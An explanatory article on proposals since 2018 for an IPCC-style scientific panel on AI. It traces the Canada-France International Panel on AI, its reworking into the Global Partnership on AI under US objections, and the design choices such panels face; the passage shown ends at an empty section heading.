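# Proposals for an intergovernmental scientific panel on AI since 2018

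## What is an intergovernmental scientific panel, and why propose one for AI?

An intergovernmental scientific panel is a standing body of member governments for which scientists write reports. The governments choose a subject, the scientists review the research on it, and their report gives ministries and negotiators in every member country the same account of the evidence. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. Since 2018 governments, companies, researchers and the United Nations have proposed a similar panel for artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the IPCC as the model. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel).

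### Scientific assessment

An intergovernmental scientific panel produces scientific assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research that experts write to inform policy. *Scientific assessments* (Scholes, Schreiner and Snyman-Van der Walt, 2017) distinguishes them from ordinary scientific reviews, which one or a few experts write for specialists in about a year, on a question that arose within their own field. Teams from many disciplines write a large assessment over 18 to 36 months for decision-makers, who pose the questions. The teams use plain language, state how confident they are in their judgements, and respond publicly to reviewers' comments, often thousands of them. The paper recommends this process only for problems that are both technically complex and socially contested, and considers a short expert report sufficient for uncontroversial technical questions.

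An assessment involves no new experiments. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012, partly on the IPCC's example. Its guide for authors excludes new primary research but lets them re-analyse existing data and models to answer a specific question (IPBES, 2018).

Assessment also stops short of policy advice, at least in principle. The IPCC (2024) describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Authors may discuss the consequences of various responses to climate change, but they do not tell governments which to adopt. This distinction can be hard to maintain. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science, and their reports advocated agroecology and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia were among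 the countries that rejected the result, according to *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025).

Inspection and regulation are further removed from a scientific panel's work. Inspectors have the right to enter sites and collect unpublished information, while regulators set and enforce rules. In the nuclear field, different bodies do these jobs. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955, only evaluates the evidence on radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the committee's findings to shape safety standards and sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. Velasco and colleagues argue that this separation protects the committee's credibility by shielding its scientists from political pressure. Their evidence,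 a handful of institutional histories, is suggestive but not conclusive. They acknowledge that the separation also leaves the committee reliant on others to act on its findings.

### One IPCC report, step by step

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Their representatives meet in a plenary, which makes the major decisions and elects a Bureau to guide the scientific work. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports. In each cycle, three working groups report on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways of limiting climate change). A synthesis report combines their findings.

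To start an IPCC report, governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate experts for a scoping meeting, and those the Bureau chooses draft an outline. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the plenary then decides whether the report should go ahead and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments thus influence the content before anyone has written a chapter, and some have opposed mentioning terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage.

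Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau then list candidate authors, and the Bureau of the relevant working group selects from them. It may add people whose publications it knows, and it must balance disciplines, regions, gender, and new and experienced authors. Governments can therefore nominate authors but not appoint them. IPBES uses a similar process, but government nominees should make up 80% of the selected experts and nominees of other organisations the remaining 20%.

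The authors then write a first draft, which outside experts review, normally for eight weeks under rules that the IPCC (2013) still uses. A second draft follows, together with a first draft of the summary for policymakers, a short digest of the main findings. Governments and experts review the text at the same time, for at least eight weeks. Review editors, usually two to four per chapter, check that the authors have considered every comment. The IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' replies after completing the report. Before the final meeting, governments comment once more in writing on the summary.

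At that meeting, government delegates go through the summary line by line, with authors present, until they agree, a process the IPCC calls "approval". The chapters behind the summary receive only "acceptance", which means that governments endorse them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each line. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters' content. During approval, the authors also judge whether amendments are scientifically correct, according to Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. Delegates can dispute wording and emphasis but should not be able to insert claims the chapters don't support. However, after acceptance, authors may have to change a chapter to keep it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

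Governments put up with this because the summary is the part people use. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, describes the summaries as the IPCC's most circulated products, whose sentences end up in ministers' speeches and in negotiations. A government that has agreed to every line will find it awkward to dispute the science later. The procedure also gives governments a chance to soften lines they dislike, which Velasco and colleagues list among the model's drawbacks, along with slowness.

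### How long a cycle takes

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and an IPBES cycle at three. The IPCC itself says five to seven years. Its cycles used to be much shorter. The first lasted 21 months, the third four years and the sixth, from October 2015 to March 2023, almost seven and a half, according to the dates in the climate news site Carbon Brief's *Q&A* of April 2026. The Covid-19 pandemic and an unusually large number of reports partly explain the length of the sixth cycle. Procedure probably explains some of the longer trend, since Scholes and colleagues regard the first assessment as closer to an expert report and date the present form to the second. A panel can also save time by reducing review. IPBES rules include a fast track in which experts and governments review one draft together, while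 the standard route has an expert review followed by a joint one.

Governments can stall a panel without touching its text, because they control its schedule and budget. The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023, and its members have still not agreed when the three main reports should appear. Some want all three in time for the UN's 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the reports on impacts and mitigation published afterwards, arguing that developing countries need more time to prepare and review them. Some delegations suspect deliberate delay, and observers think both motives play a part. In October 2026, a meeting in Addis Ababa failed to settle either the timeline, on the sixth attempt, or the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reported that this left the IPCC in a "serious funding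 crisis". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December and put off the timeline until March. Drafting has continued, though one of the scientists leading the work said it could go on only "under very difficult conditions".

### The problem with AI

The proposals for AI share the complaint that governments have no common account of the technology that they all trust. Velasco and colleagues write that science has reached no consensus on what AI is or what effects it can have, and that policy made without one is liable to be scrapped and redone. (Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital office, so this is partly an institution's case for its own project.) An assessment could give governments with different priorities the same starting facts, or at least show them which facts are in doubt,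 but it could not determine how they should weigh jobs against growth or safety against speed.

Outsiders may struggle to get evidence about AI because most innovation in the field takes place inside companies. The climate panel hardly faces this problem, since earlier panels dealt mainly with academic and public-sector science. Published work on AI is also slanted. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out that industry funds much AI research, which tilts the field towards commercial applications and away from effects on society.

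Copying the IPCC's rules would not solve this. IPCC authors may use industry reports and unpublished material, but only if they can justify using them and reviewers can see them. Test results that a company keeps to itself, or shares in confidence with a few people, would stay out of the report. This is one reason researchers dispute whether the IPCC model suits AI.

### Intergovernmental and international panels

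An intergovernmental scientific panel brings together experts from around the world, and its members are governments, which set the rules, agree the questions and usually approve the summary. An international panel also has experts from many countries, but a single government, a foundation or a group of companies may have convened it. The two are easy to confuse, and many proposals described as "an IPCC for AI" did not include governments as members.

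Two biodiversity assessments suggest how government involvement can affect an assessment's methods and influence. The organisers of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 sought intergovernmental status but failed to get it, so they raised money from foundations, non-governmental organisations and companies. That left them free to experiment. They recruited more women, more people from developing countries and more early-career researchers than the IPCC typically does, and government agencies still took up their findings. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 drew on more than 1,500 scientists and was of high technical quality, but governments largely ignored it. Scholes and colleagues attributed this to a lack of legitimacy, because its organisers had worked largely apart from the governments they hoped to reach and no body with a mandate to act had requested it.

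These cases count against the idea that only government membership makes an assessment influential, though two cases cannot settle the matter, and Scholes had himself taken part in the Millennium assessment. The categories can also mix. Governments decided to create the UN Panel, but its members are individual experts.

### Seven design choices

Anyone who proposes a panel has to answer seven questions or leave them for others to answer later. The two established panels have answered them as follows.

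| Design choice | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | The Bureau, mostly from lists that governments and observer organisations supply | A 25-member expert panel, with 80% of places for government nominees |
| Who sets the questions | The plenary, using an outline that experts draft | The plenary, using requests from governments and suggestions from others |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | Governments, line by line for the summary |
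| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Biodiversity and what nature contributes to people |
| Frequency | Six to seven years | About three years |
| Access to company information | No special access; authors use published work and unpublished material that reviewers can see | No special access; authors use published work, grey literature, and indigenous and local knowledge |
| Money | UN agencies and voluntary contributions | A trust fund |

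Proposals usually give funding less attention than it deserves. The UN radiation committee draws on the UN's regular budget, which is stable but keeps the committee small. The IPCC's mix of funding sources supports a larger operation but makes it dependent on donors. IPBES has flexibility but must constantly raise funds, which Velasco and colleagues think may influence its priorities.

The choices also constrain each other. Line-by-line approval takes preparation and long meetings, so a panel that has to report every year could hardly keep the IPCC's full procedure. A broader scope requires more authors and money. Access to company information might depend on promises of confidentiality, which are hard to reconcile with publishing review drafts and comments.

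### Timeline

- 2018: Canada and France propose the International Panel on AI (IPAI).
- June 2020: The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) begins work.
- October 2023: Seven authors from industry and think tanks propose the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS).
- September 2024: UN members decide in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI.
- August 2025: The General Assembly creates the UN Panel through resolution 79/325.
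- March 2026: The UN Panel holds its first meeting.

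## What did Canada and France propose in 2018?

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI (IPAI), in which experts from government, science, industry and civil society would study AI and its effects. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, presented it as an IPCC for AI. The two governments developed the idea in a joint statement of June 2018, a mandate of December 2018, and a draft Declaration and fact sheet of May 2019. None of these texts names the IPCC, and most of its distinctive features are missing from all of them.

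### From study group to panel

Both governments were funding AI when they took up the idea. Canada had launched a national AI strategy worth C$125 million. Macron presented a French strategy on 29 March 2018, with €1.5 billion of public money through 2022. The French strategy's pillars included research funding, the release of public data sets and rules that would let companies experiment, according to Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*. Nicolas Miailhe (2018) writes in *AI & Global Governance* that Macron proposed a panel at the same launch. Innovation ministers from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had adopted a joint statement on AI in Montreal the day before.

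On 7 June 2018, ministers from Canada and France issued the two countries' first joint text, the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). It called for "an international study group" that could become a global point of reference on AI research and best practices. Government experts would form the group's core, joined by recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The group "must be able to work independently" as it analysed scientific, technical and socioeconomic information and identified the consequences of using AI. A small permanent structure would support it. A task force would recommend the group's scope and governance by the end of the year and share the results within the G7.

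Of all the texts, this one came closest to describing a scientific assessment. However, independence is hard to reconcile with a core of government experts, who normally answer to a ministry. A press release from the Canadian prime minister's office, which the Montreal research institute Mila reproduced in *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, listed experts from government, industry and civil society but not scientists. The omission may have been careless drafting. But in *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018), the Canadian research organisation CIFAR welcomed the group as a way to understand how to develop AI that benefits everyone, which also suggests that supporters expected something other than a review of evidence.

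That autumn, Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, told a UN forum on internet governance in Paris that he would use France's G7 presidency in 2019 to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence", referring to the climate panel. He wanted it to have a broad scope and to work with civil society, leading scientists and innovators. The OECD, a policy body of mostly wealthy democracies, would support it on innovation, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, on ethics. He thought the panel would have to include ethical reflection to deserve the comparison with the IPCC. AI specialists would meet in mid-2019 to lay the foundations.

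The rest of the speech helps explain why the panel's design soon departed from the IPCC's. Macron contrasted a "Californian" internet, run by powerful companies without a democratic mandate, with a Chinese one under state control. He wanted a third path, in which governments, companies and civil society would regulate together, and he called for multilateral cooperation that went beyond states. The IPCC's members are governments, so Macron was borrowing its reputation for a body he wanted to build on a different principle.

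### The first arguments over an "IPCC for AI"

Miailhe, a co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, published his essay with United Nations University on 20 December 2018, two weeks after the mandate. He began by observing that countries differ in how much risk they will accept for innovation. In a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC, respondents in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were roughly twice as willing as those in the United Kingdom, Germany and Belgium to let an AI robot perform major surgery on them. States and companies were also competing in markets where the winner takes most of the gains. Governments that insisted on safety and privacy might therefore fall behind for a time, and the pressure to keep up could lower standards everywhere.

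Miailhe thought a panel would give these governments "a solid base of facts and benchmarks". He credited the IPCC with doing this for climate policy, in a process that led to the Paris Agreement, and he considered AI similarly complex and uncertain.

This argument is weak where it assumes that shared facts would lead to higher standards. A government may understand the risks and still relax its rules because a rival has done so. Better evidence might show that a risk is larger than both had assumed, or make it harder to deny, but it would not remove the advantage of moving first. The climate precedent was also slow, since the Paris Agreement came 27 years after the IPCC was founded. Miailhe himself claimed only that a panel could prepare the way for governance where countries could find common ground.

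Miailhe also wanted an AI panel to differ in some ways from the IPCC, which critics had faulted for imprecise statements of certainty, value judgements hidden in its assessments, and too little attention to political and cultural context. He thought an AI panel would need to be more open to civil society and stricter about "grey literature", meaning work outside peer-reviewed journals. In AI, this ranged from reports by national academies to articles he considered fear-mongering. Stricter scrutiny would have required rules for authors and reviewers, which the December mandate did not include.

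Miailhe also described the IPCC as a "multi-stakeholder platform", a term for bodies in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. Many kinds of people contribute to the IPCC's reports, but only governments are members, which distinguishes it from most international gatherings of AI experts.

In the week of the mandate's release, Eline Chivot, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, argued against the panel in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI" Will Only Set Back Global Cooperation on AI*. She reported that France was using the Montreal conference to win partners for "an IPCC of AI". She accepted the model for climate science, where she thought there was an objective truth to find, but argued that no panel could settle ethical questions about AI or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for progress. She also thought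 the panel would duplicate existing work at the UN and in the European Union. She argued that the G7 would do better to help research laboratories collaborate on uses of AI in fields such as manufacturing and health.

Chivot's ethical objection is only partly right. The IPCC also reports on how to limit climate change, a subject full of disputes about values, and it handles them by describing the consequences of each option without choosing one. An AI panel could likewise report how often a hiring system rejects qualified applicants from different groups, and let governments decide how much disparity to tolerate. But its founders would have to write that restraint into its rules. Her objection that the panel would duplicate existing work was weaker, because her European examples, a cooperation agreement and a group drafting ethical guidelines, were not standing reviews of the world's AI research.

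### What the mandate said

Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced the panel's mandate with Canadian and French ministers on 6 December 2018. They were at a one-day G7 conference with about 150 participants, whom the G7 partners had selected, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. The text he published is only a few paragraphs long, but it gives the panel several jobs.

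The panel's mission would have been "to support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". Adoption is a policy goal, and a contested one for some uses of AI. The word "responsible" would have allowed the panel to warn against particular systems, but its experts would have been in an awkward position if the evidence suggested keeping AI out of criminal sentencing, for example. The panel would also have conducted its analysis "in order to guide AI policy development", and the mandate has no counterpart to the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy.

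The panel would "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members". Governments have a similar power in the IPCC, but they use it within a regular cycle that covers the whole subject every few years. This lets readers see how the evidence has changed, and a government that dislikes a topic has to argue against it in front of the others. A panel that works on request can respond faster to what ministries need, but it can also go for years without examining a subject that no member wants to raise. Canada and France did not explain who would count as a member, whether a single member could commission a report, or who could refuse a request.

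Working groups "or other multistakeholder mechanisms" would share information, among other things. In the IPCC, working groups write the assessment. The groups Canada and France proposed might have done the same, or served as forums where officials and companies compared experiences.

Canada and France wanted the panel to cover AI from six perspectives: scientific and technological advances, economic transformation, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. This was a very broad remit for a body with no assigned budget. It also combined questions researchers can answer by measurement, such as how quickly a technology is improving or how many jobs it affects, with questions that are partly legal and moral, such as whether a government respects human rights. The eight sample themes leaned towards social policy and included data, privacy, trust, work and justice. AI safety,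 which dominated the 2023 proposals, was not a separate theme, though it might have fitted under "trust".

Finally, the panel would monitor what the G7, the G20, the OECD, the UN and others were doing on AI, look for gaps and "maximise coordination". The IPCC has no comparable duty to coordinate other organisations' programmes. Such coordination might have been useful, since many bodies were starting work on AI at once, but it requires staff who know the programmes and organisations willing to be coordinated. The panel would also have needed authors, reviewers and time for its assessments, and Canada and France did not say which job had priority.

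The mandate also omitted the June promise of independent work and contained no substitute for it, such as a rule on conflicts of interest. The task force was due to advise on governance by the end of 2018, but the mandate set out the panel's purposes and left its working arrangements for later.

### The structure of 2019

Bains, Canada's innovation minister, and Cédric O, France's new digital minister, set out that machinery in two drafts released for discussion on 16 May 2019. One was an organisational fact sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

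A yearly high-level meeting would give the panel strategic direction. A steering committee with representatives of states, industry, science and civil society would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. Each working group would take a topic, such as governance, innovation or development. A secretariat would handle administration. The experts would meet once a year in a "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary", which would carry out the work plan and "produce report".

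The IPCC's plenary is a meeting of governments that makes the final decisions. The plenary Canada and France proposed would have been a conference of experts, with governments exercising influence through the high-level meeting and steering committee above it. That arrangement could have spared authors from negotiating line by line with diplomats. It would also have given industry a share in overseeing a body meant to study industry's products. There was a reason to involve companies, since they hold much of the evidence on AI, but the fact sheet did not require them to disclose any of it in exchange for their seats.

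A single annual meeting also leaves little time for an assessment. The working groups could have prepared texts between meetings, but the fact sheet did not provide for outside review. The list of outputs also raises doubt about the panel's purpose, because it put promotion ("showcase key achievements in AI") before adopting reports on AI developments and specific issues.

The participating countries would commit to "consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions. In the French government's French-language fact sheet, *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, they would take the conclusions into account and support them. In the IPCC, governments argue over the text before they endorse it, but IPAI's members would have promised their support before the experts had written anything, with no stated chance to change the text. Governments rarely promise that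 much, so they would probably have read "consider and advance" as a courtesy. Under the fact sheet, the panel would "adopt" its reports, which might have allowed some form of government approval, but the fact sheet did not specify which body would adopt them.

Canada and France published slightly different versions of the sheet. Canada's had an "independent Secretariat", while the French government's English version, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, had only a "Secretariat". Even in the Canadian text, "independent" now described the administrative office, whereas in June 2018 it had described the experts. O also called for an international "platform" in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019), but for an international "expertise" in the French government's *Canada and France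 work with international community to support the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019). This may only be a matter of translation, but a platform is different from a body of expertise, and the drafts had elements of both.

### Ten values as a condition of entry

The other draft was the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Participants would commit to ten shared values, and would apply them to their own development and use of AI as well as to the panel's work. The values were:

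- a human-centric and ethical approach, grounded in human rights;
- the participation of science, business, civil society and governments;
- innovation, growth and well-being;
- the UN's goals for sustainable development;
- diversity and inclusion;
- transparency and openness;
- trust and accountability;
- democratic values, processes and institutions;
- narrower digital divides;
- international scientific collaboration.

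Most governments could sign most of this list. The explanation of democratic values is more demanding because it covers the rule of law, the free market and the freedom of the press. A one-party state could hardly have signed it in good faith. The IPCC does not require such a commitment, and its members include governments of every kind. When Canada and France published the draft, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest. China and the United States were not among them. The United States was the only G7 member missing, and it later opposed the panel.

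Some of the values also concerned questions that a panel ought to examine. Under transparency, participants would encourage investment, "wherever possible", in open datasets, open models and open-source software. Whether developers should release powerful models openly depends on evidence as well as principle, because open release spreads both the benefits and the opportunities for misuse. Experts could still have reported honestly on the risks, because the commitment applied to participants and not to findings. But the drafts had no rule separating the participants' commitments from the experts' conclusions.

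The Declaration acknowledged that the values might conflict and that participants would have to set priorities. It also provided for a review of its text and the panel's governance within three years of the panel's launch.

### How much of the IPCC was there to lose?

The three rounds of drafting left most of the basic design choices open.

| Design choice | Statement, June 2018 | Mandate, December 2018 | Drafts, May 2019 |
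|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Open | Open | Open |
| Who sets the questions | Open | Members, through requests | High-level meeting gives "strategic direction" |
| Who approves the text | Open | Open | The panel "adopts" reports; no procedure |
| Scope | AI developments and their consequences | Six perspectives, plus coordination | Six sample topics, plus showcasing achievements |
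| Frequency | Open | On request | One experts' meeting a year |
| Access to company information | No special access; industry experts take part | No special access; industry takes part | No special access; industry sits on the steering committee |
| Money | Open | Open | Open |

Canada and France had not settled whether the AI panel would be a body of governments or what its task would be. It would be unfair to hold a discussion draft to rules that the IPCC has refined over decades, but the IPCC was a body of governments from the beginning, and its task was to assess climate change. The AI panel's French name also left out the word "intergovernmental". The climate panel is a *groupe d'experts intergouvernemental*, while the AI panel would have been a *groupe international d'experts*.

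Like the IPCC, the proposed panel would draw on existing research, bring in experts from many countries and disciplines, and take direction from governments. Many expert committees that are not usually compared with the IPCC also have these features. In October 2019, a researcher interviewed in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* called the IPCC the inspiration for the project but expected the new body to work differently.

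Not all of the departures from the IPCC model were weaknesses. Line-by-line approval has drawbacks, and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment influenced government agencies without it. Yearly meetings also suited AI better than the IPCC's long cycle. But an assessment without government approval needs another source of authority, such as a transparent choice of authors, open review or a reputation for neutrality. The published drafts had no procedure for choosing authors transparently or for open review, and the adoption mission and the ten values would have made a reputation for neutrality harder to earn.

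Canada and France never proposed approval, a regular comprehensive assessment or universal membership for IPAI, so in these respects it was already far weaker than its model before anyone outside the two governments had forced a concession. In May 2019, it still had a name that suggested a panel of experts, a plan to issue reports, and its sponsors' ambition to make it the global point of reference on AI. Canada and France intended to launch it on that basis at the G7 summit in Biarritz later that year.

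## Why did their panel become the Global Partnership on AI?

The G7 leaders who met in Biarritz in August 2019 acknowledged a "Global Partnership on AI" (GPAI), and Canada and France did not launch their International Panel on AI there. When GPAI began work in June 2020, its job was to run research and pilot projects, not to write assessments.

American opposition partly explains why features of the proposed panel were lost or weakened in the partnership. There is good evidence that the United States kept the partnership out of policy-making, but weaker evidence that it forced the change of name. Scientific assessments were also dropped, although neither of the two officials who explained the US position to the press objected to them.

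### From Biarritz to the launch

G7 digital ministers were still discussing an "International Panel" in May 2019. According to the G7 chair's summary, the French presidency planned to continue the talks among sherpas, the officials who prepare summits for their leaders, until the Biarritz summit. By 26 August, the word "panel" had been dropped. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders of the G7, Australia, Chile, India and South Africa acknowledged the Global Partnership, a Canadian and French initiative, and "other related initiatives", but did not promise to join or fund the partnership.

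The leaders did promise to "continue to explore ways" to share research results and best practices, and to bring together international initiatives on AI. This wording came almost unchanged from the 2018 mandate, but their text did not include the mandate's "reports and assessments".

The promise was easy to keep. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020), a University of Toronto scorecard, gave every G7 member full marks for it, even the United States, which had stayed outside the partnership for nine of the 14 months under review.

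Canada went ahead without waiting for the United States. On 6 September 2019, the Canadian and Quebec governments announced a centre of expertise in Montreal to support the partnership, with C$10 million from the federal government over five years and C$5 million from Quebec. In late October, France hosted a forum on AI in Paris for about 450 people from 24 countries, most of them academics. The forum's recommendations were to form the first agenda for the partnership's working groups. Malik Ghallab, one of the organisers, told CNRS Le Journal that governments were still negotiating how the body would operate. He expected it to have a council of member countries, a permanent secretariat that would rely on an organisation such as the OECD, and a steering committee of experts and state representatives. Macron announced at the forum that the OECD would host the secretariat and that Paris would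 have a centre alongside Montreal's, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

By January 2020, the six G7 members other than the United States were meeting every two weeks with several other interested countries, and they hoped to launch the partnership early that year. On 28 May, G7 science and technology ministers agreed to go ahead, this time with the United States, and the partnership began on 15 June 2020. Its 15 founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Neither China nor any African country was a founding member.

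### The American objections

Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED why her government was staying out (Simonite, 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*). She feared that the group would be "too heavy-handed", and thought it "unethical to hamper and squash down the development of AI technology" until nobody wanted to use it. She also expected the group to duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of experts to advise its members on AI policy. More than 40 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which Parker did not find too restrictive.

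The partnership's limited powers make the charge of heavy-handedness hard to justify. As Simonite pointed out, its advice would not bind governments, and it would have no means of regulating companies. Parker may have been thinking of its influence. Under the drafts of May 2019, participating countries would have committed to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, so the United States could have come under pressure to follow recommendations it had no part in writing.

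Parker's complaint about duplication was stronger. Canada and France had asked their panel to guide policy and coordinate other organisations' work on AI, and the OECD was already advising governments. But an advisory network and a set of principles don't provide a regular assessment of the science, and a panel that only assessed the science would have overlapped much less with the OECD. If it had also left policy choices to governments, as the IPCC does, it would have been harder to call heavy-handed. The mandate didn't require the panel to leave those choices to governments, which made Parker's case easier.

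Cédric O, the French digital minister, had raised the issue in Washington in December 2019 with Parker's superior, Michael Kratsios. "There is a common consensus but for one country," he told Simonite afterwards. O said he sympathised with the worry that the project might slow American companies, but he pointed to China's use of facial recognition in its security apparatus. He argued that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want AI to control their populations. This gave Washington another reason to join but did little to answer Parker, who feared common rules. On duplication, France and Canada replied that under their latest plans the partnership would complement the OECD's programmes and receive some of its support from the OECD.

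By May 2020, Kratsios was making the argument about China himself in a Wall Street Journal opinion article, which the White House excerpted as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and that the partnership would bring democratic countries together behind a different vision. According to Bloomberg's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, Kratsios admitted that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but considered this one an important check on China.

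TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) interpreted the decision as a sign that Washington had heeded O's warning. That may be right, but the administration had reasons to oppose China without the French minister's warning. The two countries were in a trade war, and that same week Beijing had demanded that the US withdraw new export sanctions.

In the Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel*, Kratsios also said that a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope had led the United States to join. He said the American side had worked hard to establish that the partnership would not set standards or make policy.

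### Who changed the name?

According to the Brookings essay *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), American membership led to the new name because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change.

The G7 leaders used the new name on 26 August 2019, nine months before the United States joined on 28 May 2020, so US membership could not have caused the change.

A more modest version of the story might be true. American officials took part in the talks before Biarritz, and because a joint statement by leaders needs the consent of all of them, they could have refused to acknowledge anything called a panel. Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the essay, was also well placed to hear about it. He directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation for more than a decade and, according to the OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*, represented the organisation in G7 discussions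 on digital policy before he retired in July 2023. But the essay quotes nobody on the point, and its chronology is unreliable. It dates Canada's G7 presidency to 2017 and France's to 2018, each a year too early. These errors do not disprove his recollection about motives, but they matter because that recollection depends a good deal on the order of events.

Canada and France also had their own reasons to drop "panel". Their drafts of May 2019 gave companies a share in oversight and made showcasing achievements one of the body's main tasks, and "partnership" describes such a body better. Not everyone involved dropped the comparison with the IPCC, which Ghallab still called GPAI's inspiration that October, two months after Biarritz.

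Most likely, Canada and France changed the name as an early concession or to avoid an argument. If so, they gained little at first, because the United States stayed out for most of another year.

### What went missing

The larger changes can be seen by comparing two of the founders' own texts, the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published in December 2018 and GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

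| Feature | Mandate, December 2018 | Founding statement, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | International Panel on AI | Global Partnership on AI |
| Main product | "Reports and assessments" at members' request | "Cutting-edge research and applied activities" |
| Role in policy | Analysis to guide policy on AI | Technical work that strengthens the evidence for policy; the OECD leads on policy itself |
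| Scope | Six perspectives, from science to geopolitics | Four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, innovation and commercialisation |
| Immediate priority | None | Using AI against Covid-19 |
| Values | Human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and growth | The same, with "shared democratic values" as the OECD sets them out |
| Other bodies' work on AI | Monitor it, find gaps, "maximise coordination" | Collaborate with partners |

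The loss of the assessments mattered most. GPAI was instead to support new research and try things out. Members could still have asked its experts to review the evidence on a subject, but nobody was required to, and the statement did not provide for regular reports.

The founders removed policy guidance more subtly, by keeping the verb "guide" and changing its object. GPAI would guide the development and use of AI but no longer policy on AI. The OECD would provide "international AI policy leadership" alongside GPAI's "scientific and technical work". The founders also replaced the ten values of the 2019 draft Declaration with a reference to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which Parker had found acceptable. Brookings credits the United States with this idea and with supporting an OECD secretariat, though Macron had also wanted OECD support for the panel as early as 2018.

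GPAI kept much of the structure that Canada and France had planned for the panel in May 2019, including the steering committee, the secretariat, the working groups and the yearly meeting of experts. That structure could serve several purposes, so negotiators could change its purpose without redesigning it.

Kratsios's account of why policy guidance was dropped fits the wording of the statement, and he had been responsible for the American position. According to Brookings, some large European governments also insisted from the start that AI policy should be left to officials with formal mandates, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission.

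Parker complained about restriction and duplication, and Kratsios about standards and policy, but the assessments could have reviewed evidence without involving any of these. The mandate mentioned the assessments in only a few words, without specifying authors, a timetable or a review procedure. Probably no government had a strong reason to defend them while the negotiators argued over policy.

### Two centres and a secretariat

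GPAI's experts came from industry, civil society, governments and universities, and worked in four groups, one for each theme. The French computing institute Inria ran the Paris centre, which supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The Montreal centre, known as CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The centres supplied researchers and administrators for the groups' projects and organised the annual Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary. Canada hosted the first plenary in December 2020.

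Governments met in a council of ministers, and the secretariat at the OECD in Paris served the whole partnership. In *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2020) told the first GPAI summit that Italy, Japan and the United States would join France and Canada on the steering committee, and that six experts from outside government would also take part.

GPAI's membership grew from 15 to 29 in four years and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings regards this growth as GPAI's most demonstrable success, an impressive one when many governments were losing interest in multilateral bodies. But growth is a modest achievement for a body that its founders meant to be useful to policymakers.

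### Control, money and mission

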